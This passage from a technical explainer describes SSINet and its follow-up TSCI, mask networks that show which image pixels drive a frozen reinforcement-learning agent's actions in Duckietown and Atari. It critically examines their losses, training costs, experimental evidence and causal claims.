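The mask value is 0.5 when $z$ is 0, 0.993 when $z$ is 5, and 0.007 when $z$ is −5. It never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so a "hidden" pixel is very dark but not completely black.

The mask has one channel, which multiplies red, green and blue equally, so it can't show whether the agent relies on the dashed line's yellow color or only its brightness. Speed and steering also share this mask, and a region in it may matter for either. Dabkowski and Gal avoided a similar problem with classifiers by also giving their mask network the class to explain, which lets it produce different masks for the dog and the cat in the same photograph. They found that the network ignored this input and kept the dominant object when the named class was always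 correct. To prevent this, they named a wrong class 30% of the time and rewarded an empty mask in those cases.

### The training procedure

Training has two stages. The first trains the agent, and anyone who already has one can skip it. Shi and colleagues used three algorithms for this stage: proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy; soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the agent for varying its actions; and twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), which uses two estimates of future reward to train a policy that always chooses the same action in a given state. The full procedure, with the settings from the SSINet paper, is as follows.

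1. Train an agent with PPO, SAC or TD3, or take a finished one. Freeze its weights.
2. Run the agent on full images and record 50,000 pairs, each consisting of an image and the agent's output for it.
3. Build the mask network from the agent's encoder, also frozen, and a new decoder with random weights.
4. Draw a batch of 32 pairs. Compute a mask for each image, multiply, and feed the masked images to the agent.
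5. Compute the loss from the new outputs, the recorded outputs and the mask sizes, with $\alpha=0.04$.
6. Work out by backpropagation how the loss changes with each decoder weight, and move each weight a small step downhill (stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01).
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the decoder has gone through all 50,000 pairs 30 times, or 30 epochs.

That comes to about 47,000 updates and 1.5 million masked images. The outputs are recorded for convenience and could be recomputed, since a frozen agent without memory always gives the same output for the same image.

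The example commands from Shi and colleagues also use 50,000 pairs for Duckietown, but with a size penalty of 0.02, four times the 0.005 used for Atari. The instructions give no reason for the difference. The penalty may be larger because the maximum of the action term is also four times as large for the car's two outputs as for a set of action probabilities. In the code, the size penalty is named "reg_scale". The parameter named "alpha" in the command for training a SAC agent, set to 0.05, belongs to SAC.

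Step 6 determines what kind of access the method needs. For one image, the loss changes with the decoder's raw output $z_i$ at pixel $i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=\Big[(\pi_m-\pi_e)\cdot\sum_{c}s_{i,c}\,\frac{\partial \pi_m}{\partial \tilde s_{i,c}}+\alpha\Big]\;m_i(1-m_i)$$

where $c$ runs over the three colours and $\tilde s$ is the masked image. The bracket contains the comparison from the three-pixel policy, the benefit of showing a little more of the pixel against the cost $\alpha$. The benefit depends on $\partial\pi_m/\partial\tilde s_{i,c}$, the agent's own gradient with respect to its input. Backpropagation has to pass through the whole frozen agent to compute it, even though the update leaves the agent's weights alone.

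The factor $m_i(1-m_i)$ comes from the sigmoid. It is 0.25 for a half-visible pixel and about 0.01 for one with a mask value of 0.01, so the decoder learns about 25 times more slowly from a nearly hidden pixel. If training hides a region early because showing it has no benefit yet, the region may return only slowly once other features make it useful. Dabkowski and Gal report that a sigmoid "did not optimise properly" in their network, and they computed each mask value from two channels instead, as $|C_0|/(|C_0|+|C_1|)$. They do not explain why the sigmoid failed, and Shi and colleagues published detailed masks made with one.

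### In what sense it is self-supervised

SSINet's second stage is self-supervised, which means that a program computes the training targets from the data, whereas in supervised training people supply them. The targets here are the agent's own outputs, so nobody draws masks or labels objects. This stage doesn't use the reward either, so the 50,000 pairs could come from an agent whose reward function is lost. The first stage does need a reward because it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

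SSINet produces a mask, but its training targets are actions. For one car frame it gets two target values, a speed and a steering angle, whereas a U-Net learning segmentation from hand-drawn outlines would get 19,200, one per pixel. The agent's gradient distributes the errors in those two values over the pixels, but when several masks would give the same action, the targets don't distinguish between them. The size penalty and the shapes the decoder can easily produce then determine which mask SSINet learns.

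### How far "any agent" goes

Shi and colleagues present SSINet as suitable for any pre-trained agent. It does not depend on the algorithm used to train the agent, as their use of three algorithms illustrates. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021) make a similar claim for a separate network modelled on SSINet in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up that extends masks to time. They add that their criterion for an important feature needs no access to how the agent produces its output. SSINet's two requirements don't need this access either, but training a network to satisfy them is more demanding.

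The agent must be differentiable from its action back to its input pixels, and the investigator must be able to run that computation. This rules out a policy that chooses its moves by tree search, which isn't differentiable, and an agent behind a web interface that returns only actions. In principle, an outsider could estimate the gradient by slightly changing one mask entry at a time and querying the agent again. For the car, this would take 19,200 extra queries per masked image, or nearly 29 billion over the 1.5 million masked images of a full training run, so explainers that need only queries have to learn in some other way.

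Because of the skip connections, the decoder needs feature maps from the agent at several resolutions, the finest of them close to the size of the image. The agents in the experiments were frozen before the mask network was trained, but they met this condition because their builders had chosen encoders with a matching decoder in mind. In the code from Shi and colleagues, the command that trains the agent already sets the network type to "unet", and the command that trains the mask repeats the setting. The other agents in their comparison use RefineNet, FC-DenseNet and DeepLab-v3, which are also segmentation networks.

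An existing agent may have an encoder that is less suited to this method. Suppose its first layer uses 8 by 8 pixel filters with a stride of four, a sensible way to save computation if only the score matters. That layer reduces an 84 by 84 Atari frame to a 20 by 20 grid, so there is no finer feature map for a skip connection to carry to the decoder. The decoder could only approximate the outline of a ball a few pixels wide. Giving the decoder the raw image as an extra input, or adding a separate encoder, would probably work, but either would be a new design, and results from agents with segmentation encoders are only indirect evidence for it.

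### Borrowing the agent's encoder

Shi and colleagues give three reasons for reusing the encoder: training is faster, the mask network overfits less, and the decoder is compatible with the agent it has to explain. The time saving is moderate, because the encoder still has to process every image and reuse only avoids computing updates to its weights. Reduced overfitting is probably the better reason. The 50,000 frames come from one car on a loop of road, so many are near-duplicates, and a large network could memorise masks for them if all its weights were free, whereas fixing the encoder leaves far fewer weights to train.

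The mask can draw only on features the agent extracts. If the car's encoder responds to white and yellow stripes but hardly distinguishes a parked car from the roadside, the decoder has little information for outlining the parked car. This is often harmless or even welcome, because an agent that cannot detect an object cannot act on it, and a mask that traced the object neatly would be misleading. The restriction is harmful when the agent uses a region crudely. For example, the agent may steer partly by the average brightness of the lower left corner, while its encoder may have no feature that marks where the useful part of that corner ends. The restriction is also looser than it sounds, since the first layers of an encoder tend to preserve most of the picture and the skip connections pass their feature maps straight to the decoder.

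Reusing the agent's encoder also complicates any comparison between agents. When Shi and colleagues replace a U-Net agent with a DeepLab-v3 agent, they also replace half of the mask network. If the second agent's masks are more ragged, the agent may depend on more scattered parts of the image, or its encoder may be less suited to producing masks. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between PPO and TD3 agents with identical structures, because the two algorithms produce different encoder weights. A poorly trained agent could get a poor mask partly because the mask network relies on the agent's poor features.

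An independent encoder removes this confusion, and Dabkowski and Gal provide some evidence that one can work. They trained separate mask networks for the image classifiers AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. All three used the same frozen encoder, a ResNet-50 trained to classify photographs, so the encoder for AlexNet and GoogLeNet was not taken from the model being explained. The masks for AlexNet were slightly larger than the others, which suggests that the masks depend on the classifier as well as the encoder. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar. Perhaps those two classifiers use the same parts of a photograph, or perhaps the shared encoder produces similar outlines whichever classifier is being explained.

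Using a pre-trained encoder risks this ambiguity. An encoder that has learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object can outline a dog or a bus very well, so a mask network built on it may keep whole objects where the agent needs only a fragment. The size penalty discourages keeping the extra area, but only weakly when that area is small. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their mask network may have biases of its own. In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixel images), they trained the encoder from random weights together with the decoder for 20 epochs. They judged the resulting masks clearly interpretable and concluded that the method does not depend on a pre-trained encoder. They based this judgement on whether a person could recognise the objects after masking, which is weaker evidence than a test of what the classifier used.

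For a frozen agent, an encoder trained from scratch seems the cleanest choice in principle, because it uses no features learned by the agent or from photographs. It would need more varied recordings than a loop of road provides. One could test the encoder's influence by training two mask networks for the same agent, one with the agent's encoder and one with its own, and comparing their masks on new frames. Regions that appear in both masks are unlikely to be artifacts of either encoder.

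Dabkowski and Gal's mask network does not need the classifier after training, so someone without the classifier's weights could run it. But SSINet contains the agent's encoder, so anyone who runs it needs that part of the agent.

### When the training pays off

After training, producing a mask takes very little computation, because the agent already computes $E(s)$ to act and the mask requires only a pass through the decoder. Dabkowski and Gal's network, which has to run its own encoder, produces over 100 masks per second for 224 by 224 pixel images on a standard graphics processor, and they suggest using it on video from autonomous vehicles.

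The one-off training takes roughly as much computation as 9 million forward passes through the agent, assuming the decoder is about as large as the encoder. For each masked image, the computer runs the encoder on the full image, then the decoder, then the agent on the masked image, which makes three passes. Going back through the agent adds roughly one more, and going back through the decoder adds two, because it also needs gradients for its weights. That makes about six passes for each of the 1.5 million masked images.

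The blur method needs 769 passes for one car frame, so it would use as many passes as training the mask network after about 11,700 frames, or six episodes of 2,000 frames. A separate search for each mask, with 300 steps as in Fong and Vedaldi's work and two passes per step, would reach that number after 15,000 frames. An investigator who wants to review many hours of driving should therefore train a mask network. Explaining only the last hundred frames before a crash would take 60,000 passes with separate searches, less than 1% of the passes needed for training.

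Searching for each mask separately takes extra computation, and Dabkowski and Gal found that the strong smoothness penalty it requires also makes the masks blurry. However, a trained mask network works only for the agent it was trained on, so explaining ten agents takes ten training runs.

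## What the experiments with SSINet found

Shi and colleagues tested SSINet on the Duckietown car and on several Atari games. The car learned to follow its lane on one map, a plain loop of road, and was then tested on ten maps. In their released code, the ten maps are two versions each of five layouts: the plain loop, a corner, a U-turn, an S-turn and a zigzag. One of the ten is the training map, and the other nine test how the agent copes with roads it has never driven. Those nine are also new to the mask network, whose 50,000 training frames came from the training map.

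### A masked agent that earns more than the original

On each of the ten maps, the same frozen agent drove with the full image (the expert policy) and with the masked state (the mask policy). The mask policy earned the higher return on every map except S-turn-city. This is unlikely to be luck, because if the two policies were equally good and chance decided each map separately, the mask policy would earn the higher return on nine or more maps only about 1% of the time.

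This improvement is odd because the method is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged. The loss rewards similarity to the expert rather than better driving, so the mask policy can only drive better than the expert by failing to copy it somewhere.

The obvious explanation for the better driving, that the masks remove distractions, conflicts with what the masks are meant to show, which is what the expert's actions depend on. If hiding something made the frozen agent drive better, that thing had been influencing its actions, and the mask should have kept it. Removing distractions can help an agent, as in the work of Grooten and colleagues, but their agents learn with the mask from the start.

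Suppose a building on a new map pulls the expert's steering from 0.20 to 0.30. The mask network has learned on the old map to hide whatever lies beside the road, so it hides the building, and the mask policy steers at 0.20. If 0.20 is the better angle, the return rises. But the mask is still bad by SSINet's own loss. Hiding the building adds 0.005 to the action term, whereas keeping it would add only 0.0008 to the size term if it fills 2% of the frame, $\alpha$ is 0.04, and the program averages over pixels. Such a mask would be useful as a filter on the expert's input, but it wouldn't explain why the expert drove badly, because it hides the building that caused the error.

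That account fits new maps better than the training map, where the mask network had ample opportunity to learn which surroundings affect the steering. On the training map, a small, steady bias could be enough to raise the reward. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Duckietown reward with a term for speed. If masking raised the speed output by 0.02 on every frame, the action term would be 0.0002, too small to justify keeping even another 1% of the frame visible. The car would go slightly faster all the way round and collect more reward, even if nothing had been distracting the agent.

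Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern on Atari when they extended their masks to time. The ratio of the masked agent's return to the original agent's averaged 1 or more. Masks trained with two other objectives did equally well on this measure, but agents using them reproduced the original actions less closely. An agent's return can therefore stay the same or rise while its actions change. A better way to check whether the masked agent behaves like the original is to record frames from the expert policy and compare both agents' outputs on them, since two cars that drive separately soon see different frames.

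### New policies that see only the kept pixels

Shi and colleagues also compared the masks with older kinds of saliency map on three Atari games: Enduro (overtaking cars on a road), Seaquest (commanding a submarine) and Space Invaders (shooting descending aliens). For each method, they trained new policies that saw only the pixels it had kept, then compared the returns. The follow-up paper on time added SARFA, another saliency method, to the comparison for Enduro and Seaquest.

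| Game | SSINet | SARFA | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2755 | 2369 | 1741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2357 | 2085 | 1830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 740 | no figure | 563 | 298 |

In all three games, agents learn best from the pixels that SSINet selects. With the blur method's pixels, they reach 63% of SSINet's return on Enduro, 78% on Seaquest and 76% on Space Invaders, and with the gradient method's they reach between 30% and 40%. SARFA comes much closer to SSINet, with 86% on Enduro and 88% on Seaquest. The original comparison did not include SARFA, so it makes SSINet's lead look larger than it is.

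The follow-up averages results over five training runs but reports no measure of spread, so it is hard to judge whether the gap between SSINet and SARFA exceeds the usual variation between runs. Yang and colleagues give the same figures as the follow-up for SSINet, the blur and the gradient, so their table repeats the earlier results and does not confirm them.

The comparison also favours SSINet by design, because SSINet trains its masks so that an agent can act on the masked image, while the blur method's scores were not designed to be multiplied with the image. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of perturbation maps in general. It argues that each score ignores how features work together, so the agent may not choose its original action when given the image overlaid with the map. A low return in the table therefore shows that a map makes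 a poor mask, but the map may still have ranked the pixels sensibly. Even a high return shows only that the kept pixels are enough to learn the game, because the new policies are different agents from the frozen one.

### Which markings remain as the penalty grows

As $\alpha$ grows, the masks shrink. In Duckietown, the surroundings fade while the white edge line and the yellow dashed line remain visible. Yang and colleagues describe this in more detail for the Atari game AirRaid, using a mask network they trained to preserve the agent's reward instead of its action. With $\alpha=0$, the mask kept almost the whole screen, as expected from the loss. As they raised $\alpha$ towards 0.4, the background and the buildings faded first. The player and the enemy aircraft also grew fainter but remained the most visible parts of the frame.

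A road marking that stays in the mask under a strong penalty probably affects the car's actions, but it may not affect how well the car drives. An experimenter can test this directly in the simulator by removing a line from the road. Yang and colleagues did so with their own agent. Their study is the closest thing to an outside test, though it comes from the same laboratory as SSINet and shares three of its authors.

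Yang and colleagues compared roads with different markings over 100 random seeds, with the agent seeing the full image each time. Removing the yellow middle line hardly changed the return, removing the left white line lowered it slightly, and removing the right white line lowered it sharply. A mask network trained to match actions, as SSINet is, had highlighted all three lines. Yang and colleagues point out that lanes in Duckietown have a constant width, so the position of the right line determines where the others are.

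They conclude that the mask's attention to the yellow line is redundant. That would be right if the mask were meant to explain the return, but SSINet's masks are meant to explain actions. A car may steer a little differently without the yellow line and still stay in its lane. In that case, the line belongs in the mask even though the return does not depend on it.

Another of their measurements supports this reading. They let the agent drive for 500 steps with full images and again with masked ones, and measured how far the two sets of actions diverged. The divergence was larger on a road without the yellow line and smaller on a road with two extra yellow lines. Yellow lines evidently help the masked agent reproduce its own actions, perhaps by showing the car's position more precisely. If the altered roads' unfamiliarity alone had caused these changes, the divergence should have increased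 on both.

Yang and colleagues also trained a new agent on a road with no yellow line. The action-matching mask still highlighted the yellow line in scenes that had one. The researchers take this as proof of irrelevant attention, because the agent had learned to drive without the line. But an agent that has learned to follow white stripes may well react to a yellow one it never saw in training, in which case the mask is correct. If the agent does not react, the mask network has made a mistake, perhaps because its decoder keeps anything that looks like a lane marking. Comparing the agent's steering on the same scene with and without the yellow line would show whether it reacts.

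### Good drivers, bad drivers and their masks

Shi and colleagues also used the masks to explain why some agents drive better than others. They trained agents with seven combinations of algorithm and network structure: PPO, SAC and TD3 with U-Net, and PPO with FC-DenseNet, DeepLab-v3 and two versions of RefineNet. They then examined whether the agents with higher returns also had masks that followed the relevant parts of the road more closely.

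They measured this with two rates, which need a picture of the "true" features for comparison. The feature overlapping rate is the share of the true features that the mask keeps, and the background elimination rate is the share of everything else that it hides:

$$\text{FOR}=\frac{\text{feature pixels kept}}{\text{all feature pixels}},\qquad \text{BER}=\frac{\text{background pixels hidden}}{\text{all background pixels}}$$

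Suppose the lane markings cover 1,000 of the 19,200 pixels in one frame from the car and, for simplicity, every mask entry is either 0 or 1. A tight mask that keeps 800 marking pixels and 400 others has a feature overlapping rate of 0.80 and a background elimination rate of 17,800/18,200, or 0.98. The table compares this mask with three others. The last column gives the F1 score, a standard measure that combines the share of feature pixels that the mask keeps with the share of kept pixels that are features.

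| Mask | Feature pixels kept | Background pixels kept | FOR | BER | FOR × BER | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 800 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Loose | 800 | 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| All ones | 1,000 | 18,200 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Neither rate means much alone, because a trivial mask can reach 1 on either of them. The product is 0 for both trivial masks.

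On each of four maps, Shi and colleagues fitted straight lines that predict return from each of these rates and from their product. $R^2$, the share of the variation in return that a line accounts for, was between 0.27 and 0.55 for the feature overlapping rate, between 0.01 and 0.09 for the background elimination rate, and between 0.50 and 0.76 for the product. The background rate is almost useless by itself, but multiplying by it improves the prediction by lowering the score of masks that catch the markings by keeping everything. The F1 score was only weakly related to return.

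That last result is awkward, since F1 also rewards a mask for finding the features and penalises it for keeping the rest. The reason may be that F1 is very sensitive to extra pixels when the features are small, as the fall from 0.73 to 0.28 in the table shows. Even a mask that fits closely loses some of its score. If a line is 5 pixels wide and the mask is 7 pixels wide, F1 is 0.83 although the whole line is visible. Ragged edges could therefore obscure a real relation. Still, the relation is somewhat doubtful, because it appears with one reasonable way of combining the two quantities and fades with another.

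The data are also limited. Shi and colleagues drew the true features by hand on a sample of ten states. If a rate typically varies by 0.2 from one frame to the next, its average over ten independent frames has a standard error of about 0.06, and more if the frames resemble one another. If each of the seven combinations contributed one point per map, a measure unrelated to return would have an average $R^2$ of 0.17, and only values above 0.57 would pass the usual 5% test. Values at the low end of the 0.50 to 0.76 range would not pass. If the same agents drove on all four maps, the results also can't count as four separate confirmations.

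A more basic difficulty is that the hand-drawn features show what a person considers relevant to lane following, which may differ from what a particular agent uses. Suppose the drawing covers 1,000 pixels, including 200 for a yellow line that an agent ignores. A perfect explanation of this agent would have a feature overlapping rate of 0.80, while a mask that wrongly kept the yellow line would have a rate of 1.00. The correlation with return still suggests that better drivers have masks closer to what a person would choose, but it can't show that the masks are right about any one driver.

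The algorithms may also have been trained on different roads. In the example commands that Shi and colleagues provide, PPO and SAC train on the plain loop, but TD3 trains on the map with the corner. If the published TD3 agent came from that command, its masks and returns reflect the different road as well as the different algorithm. Among the structures, the two RefineNet agents are the most closely matched. They differ only in the part that extracts features, since one uses a ResNet and the other a MobileNet, a network designed to run on small devices. This difference also affects the mask network, which uses the same features.

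### Attention shift

Agents often drive worse on new maps, and Shi and colleagues attribute this to what they call attention shift. The masks follow the lane markings on the training map but move to areas irrelevant to the task on an unfamiliar road, and the researchers infer that the agent has begun to rely on those areas. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case with their reward-matching masks. In a zigzag turn, which had not occurred in training, the mask lay on the grass, and they suggest that such shifts accumulate until the car fails.

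The inference assumes that the mask accurately shows what the agent is using, which is uncertain on a new map. The decoder learned to produce masks from frames of the old road. An unfamiliar bend can produce combinations of features that the decoder never encountered in training, and it will still output a mask. That mask may mark the grass while the agent is still steering by the white line. The second example does little to rule this out, because Yang and colleagues' mask network also takes its encoder from the agent, so both mask networks could fail in the same way on an unfamiliar turn.

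The bad driving could also be the cause of the shift in the mask rather than its result. When a car starts to leave its lane, the camera view contains more grass and fewer markings, so the mask may show grass because little else is in view. To support the proposed explanation, the masks would have to shift while the car is still well placed in its lane.

On nearly all of the new maps, the agent earned a higher return with the mask than without it. If the masks had generally lost the road there, the agent would have received mostly grass and should have driven worse. The masks must therefore have kept enough of the road most of the time, which counts against a general breakdown of the mask network. The higher return also complicates the attention-shift account, because on those maps the masks cannot be showing everything that held the expert back. However, an average over a whole map could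 hide either kind of error in the few seconds before a failure.

Separating the two would require checking the frames where the drift occurs. The first step is to record frames from the expert policy on the new map and compute the action difference between the full and masked image for each. If the difference is much larger than on the old map, the mask no longer meets its own requirement and explains nothing about that frame. A small difference is encouraging but not conclusive, because on a straight stretch, for example, the agent might steer straight ahead whatever parts of the image the mask leaves visible.

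The second step is to change the scene by having the simulator draw the same view with different grass or without the lane markings. The unmasked agent's steering in each case shows whether it depends on the grass or the markings.

| Change to the scene | If the agent now relies on the grass | If the mask network is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Different grass, same markings | Steering changes | Steering stays the same |
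| Same grass, no markings | Steering stays the same | Steering changes |

Real results would be less tidy, since an agent can depend on both. It would help to make changes of similar size elsewhere in the frame, such as in the sky, to measure how much irrelevant changes affect the steering. Yang and colleagues' experiment with the lane lines shows that such editing is practical, although they measured returns on whole roads instead of testing single frames with a drifting mask.

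A third step is to retrain the decoder on frames that the same frozen agent recorded on the new map, which takes little compute compared with training an agent. If the new masks return to the lane markings, the earlier drift was an error of the mask network. If they stay on the grass, it is more likely that the agent's attention shifted, though a decoder that depends on the agent's encoder may produce poor masks for the new road however long it trains. Searching for a separate mask for each frame, as Fong and Vedaldi did for photographs, avoids that limitation.

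### Independent evidence

No group outside the original laboratory appears to have published a replication of these experiments. Saulières describes SSINet in his survey, and Duckietown, the project behind the simulator, summarises the work on its website, but neither reports new measurements.

The closest independent work is by Zuo and colleagues, who trained mask networks for frozen agents in six environments, including Enduro and Seaquest. They report more faithful masks than those of five other methods. Their results neither confirm nor contradict SSINet's figures, because SSINet is not one of the five and their loss also includes a term for the hidden part of the image. The results do support the general approach under conditions that SSINet's experiments did not cover, since the Atari agents came pretrained from a public library and nobody had chosen their encoders to suit a mask decoder.

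Shi and colleagues released one PPO agent with a U-Net and the mask network trained for it, along with their own map files and a modified simulator file. Anyone repeating the Duckietown work could start from these files and use them for the first two steps of the attention-shift check, which need no training.

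## Masks that cover time as well as space

The Duckietown car can steer from a single image because one view of the lane markings shows where the road goes. Many tasks need more than one image, and *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) gives Pong as an example. One screen shows the positions of the ball and paddles, but the best place for the paddle also depends on the ball's direction and speed. If the ball is 40 pixels from the left edge in one frame and 43 in the next, it is moving right at 3 pixels per frame. A third frame would show whether its speed is changing.

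Agents can get this information through frame stacking, in which the input at each step is a stack of the latest frames, usually four for Atari. Hausknecht and Stone examined 49 Atari games and could not identify one in which four frames left the state of the game uncertain. A recurrent agent can instead receive one frame at a time because it has a memory, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step from the new frame and the old memory.

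Shi and colleagues used SSINet to explain Atari agents that received stacks of four frames. SSINet produces one mask per stack and multiplies all four frames by it. To keep a moving ball visible in every frame, the mask has to keep all four of the ball's positions, so each frame keeps four ball-sized patches, only one of which contains the ball. Such a mask can't show whether the agent uses the ball's latest position or its path.

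The 2021 follow-up to SSINet, TSCI (temporal-spatial causal interpretation), can mask each frame in the stack differently. Like SSINet, it combines the agent's frozen encoder with a new U-Net decoder, but it derives its loss from a theory of temporal causality.

### Granger's definition, applied to an agent

*Advances in causal discovery methods for ecological time series* recounts the economist Clive Granger's definition of cause for time series, in which one series causes another if all the available information predicts the second series better than the same information without the first. *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* describes the usual test, which is to leave the past of one series out of a forecasting model and check whether the forecasts get worse. For example, rainfall "Granger-causes" a river's level if rainfall records improve the forecast of that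 level even after the forecaster has used the river's own past and everything else on record.

This definition identifies causes by whether they improve prediction, so it can differ from the ordinary meaning of "cause". *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* gives the example of a chain in which X drives Y and Y drives Z. X causes Z, but X's history adds nothing to a forecast that already uses Y. The definition can also miss a direct cause when another series contains the same information.

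Shi and colleagues adapt the definition to agents. They divide the input into features, each with its values in all the stacked frames, such as the ball in its last four positions. A set of features causes the agent's actions if the agent acts better with all its information than without that set. "Better" means closer to the optimal action $a^*_t$. Let $a_t$ and $v_t$ be the agent's action and its estimate of future reward (the value) on the full input, and $\tilde a_t$ and $\tilde v_t$ the same outputs after the removal of the features. The contribution of the removed features over an episode is

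$$\Delta\varepsilon=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\Big(\big[d(a^*_t,\tilde a_t)+\alpha|v^*_t-\tilde v_t|\big]-\big[d(a^*_t,a_t)+\alpha|v^*_t-v_t|\big]\Big)$$

The first square bracket is the agent's error without the features, and the second is its error with them. If the difference is positive, at least one of the removed features is a cause. The distance $d$ is Euclidean for continuous actions and Wasserstein for discrete ones. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The value term has a small weight $\alpha$ and can be left out if the agent comes without a value estimate. This $\alpha$ is different from SSINet's, which stands for the size penalty.

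Granger's test fits a new forecasting model after leaving a series out, whereas TSCI gives the reduced input to the same frozen agent. TSCI's approach is better because the frozen agent is the one that needs explaining. For example, an agent might steer a car by the left lane marking although the right one would serve equally well. A refitted model would do just as well without the left marking, but the frozen agent's steering would change.

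Using the optimal action is harder to defend, because Granger compares forecasts with what actually happened. In the earlier example, the building pulls the car's steering from 0.20 to 0.30. If 0.20 is optimal, removing the building reduces the error from 0.10 to 0, so $\Delta\varepsilon$ is −0.10 and the building does not count as a cause, even though it is the only reason the car steers at 0.30.

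### How the triangle inequality removes the optimal action

Nobody knows the optimal action in most games, so the formula is not usable as it stands. Proposition 1 of the TSCI paper gets round this with the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. With the agent's original action as the third point,

$$d(a^*_t,\tilde a_t)\le d(a^*_t,a_t)+d(a_t,\tilde a_t)$$

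Moving one term to the left gives $d(a^*_t,\tilde a_t)-d(a^*_t,a_t)\le d(a_t,\tilde a_t)$. The same step works for the value estimates. Adding up over the episode gives an upper bound that contains only the agent's own outputs:

$$\Delta\varepsilon\;\le\;\widehat{\Delta\varepsilon}=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\big(d(\tilde a_t,a_t)+\alpha|\tilde v_t-v_t|\big)$$

The bound can't be negative. If a mask brings it to 0, then $\Delta\varepsilon$ for the hidden features is at most 0, so by the definition none of them counts as a cause. The argument requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as both of TSCI's choices do. SSINet's squared difference doesn't. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

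The bound also corrects the result for the building. Hiding the building changes the action from 0.30 to 0.20, so the bound is 0.10, and a mask has to keep the building to bring the bound to 0. The bound, which the researchers minimise, is therefore a better guide to the agent's behaviour than the definition they derived it from.

### Where time enters the loss

The full loss adds a reward for hiding pixels. Let $g(s_t)$ be the mask for the stacked frames $s_t$, and let $\tilde a_t$ and $\tilde v_t$ now be the agent's outputs on the masked state:

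$$L_{\text{TSCI}}=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\big(d(\tilde a_t,a_t)+\alpha|\tilde v_t-v_t|\big)-\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T}\lVert 1-g(s_t)\rVert_1$$

The last term has the same effect as SSINet's size penalty. Every mask entry lies between 0 and 1, so $\lVert 1-g\rVert_1$ equals the number of entries minus $\lVert g\rVert_1$. Rewarding hidden area at the rate $\beta$ therefore differs from penalising kept area at the same rate only by a constant, which doesn't affect training.

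The action term does differ from SSINet's, using a plain distance instead of a squared one. In the three-pixel policy, with contributions of 1.0, 0.3 and 0 and a penalty of 0.04, SSINet's loss gave the mask (1, 0.56, 0), which reduced the action by a tenth. With a plain distance, a pixel's marginal benefit stays equal to its contribution even as the error shrinks. The second pixel's benefit of 0.3 therefore always exceeds the penalty, and the best mask becomes (1, 1, 0), which reproduces the action exactly.

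The value term can make the mask keep pixels that don't affect the agent's action. For example, the value estimate of Mott and colleagues' ordinary Ms. Pac-Man agent depended mostly on the score display, so a TSCI mask could keep that display even if covering it never changed the agent's moves.

For an agent without memory, the sum over the episode does almost nothing. Its action at step $t$ depends on $s_t$ alone, and $s_t$ comes from a recording of the agent playing with full images, so masking one state has no effect on the next. The loss splits into one separate term per step:

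$$L_{\text{TSCI}}=\text{constant}+\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big[\gamma^t\big(d(\tilde a_t,a_t)+\alpha|\tilde v_t-v_t|\big)+\beta\lVert g(s_t)\rVert_1\Big]$$

Shuffling all the steps of all the episodes, with each step keeping its weight $\gamma^t$, would leave the total unchanged. The discount reduces the weight of later actions but not of later masks. With $\gamma=0.99$, a pixel in the last of 64 states would have to contribute almost twice as much to the action as a pixel in the first to be included in the mask. But the mask network doesn't receive the step number as input, so in practice early states count for more in training.

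The loss connects one step with another only if the agent is recurrent and its memory comes from masked frames. An object that the mask hides at step 7 is then missing from the memory at step 10, so an error in the action at step 10 can train the mask network to keep the object at step 7. The agents that Shi and colleagues explained had a memory, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) placed after the encoder, but in their formula each action is a function of the current state alone, with no symbol for the memory.

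Training does not let the masked agent keep acting and experience the results in either case. One version of Yang and colleagues' reward-matching masks comes closer. The agent acts once on the masked image and then continues for nine steps with full images, and the objective compares the discounted reward of those ten steps with what the agent would have received without the mask. In Duckietown, these masks kept the same white lines as the one-step version, but further ahead on the road. This approach requires the simulator and its rewards, while TSCI needs neither once the episodes are recorded.

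### Causes, or pixels that suffice

Before the move to the upper bound, TSCI's stated objective requires every non-empty subset of the features that the mask keeps to have a positive contribution, so removing any such subset from the full input must make the agent act worse. The loss imposes only the weaker condition that the agent does not need the hidden features. Shi and colleagues treat this condition as an easier way to implement the stricter one, but the two are not equivalent when features are redundant.

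Take again the rule "turn left if either marking bends left", on a road where both markings bend left and turning left is optimal.

| Markings the mask keeps | Action unchanged, as the loss requires | Removing any kept marking from the full image makes the action worse |
|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | no, the other still bends left |
| Left only | yes | no, the right one still bends left |
| Right only | yes | no, the left one still bends left |
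| Neither | no | nothing to remove |

No mask meets both conditions. Minimizing the loss, as with SSINet's, selects one marking, which would not count as a cause under the strict definition. This is the same weakness in Granger's definition, and it matters more here than in most uses because successive frames of a game share most of their content.

Driving the bound to zero therefore identifies a sufficient set of pixels, as SSINet's loss does. The word "causal" still has some basis, because hiding pixels and running the agent is an experiment on the agent. When only the kept pixels are visible, removing one of them will usually change the output, because otherwise the size penalty would have hidden it too. Removing the same pixel from the full image may not change the output.

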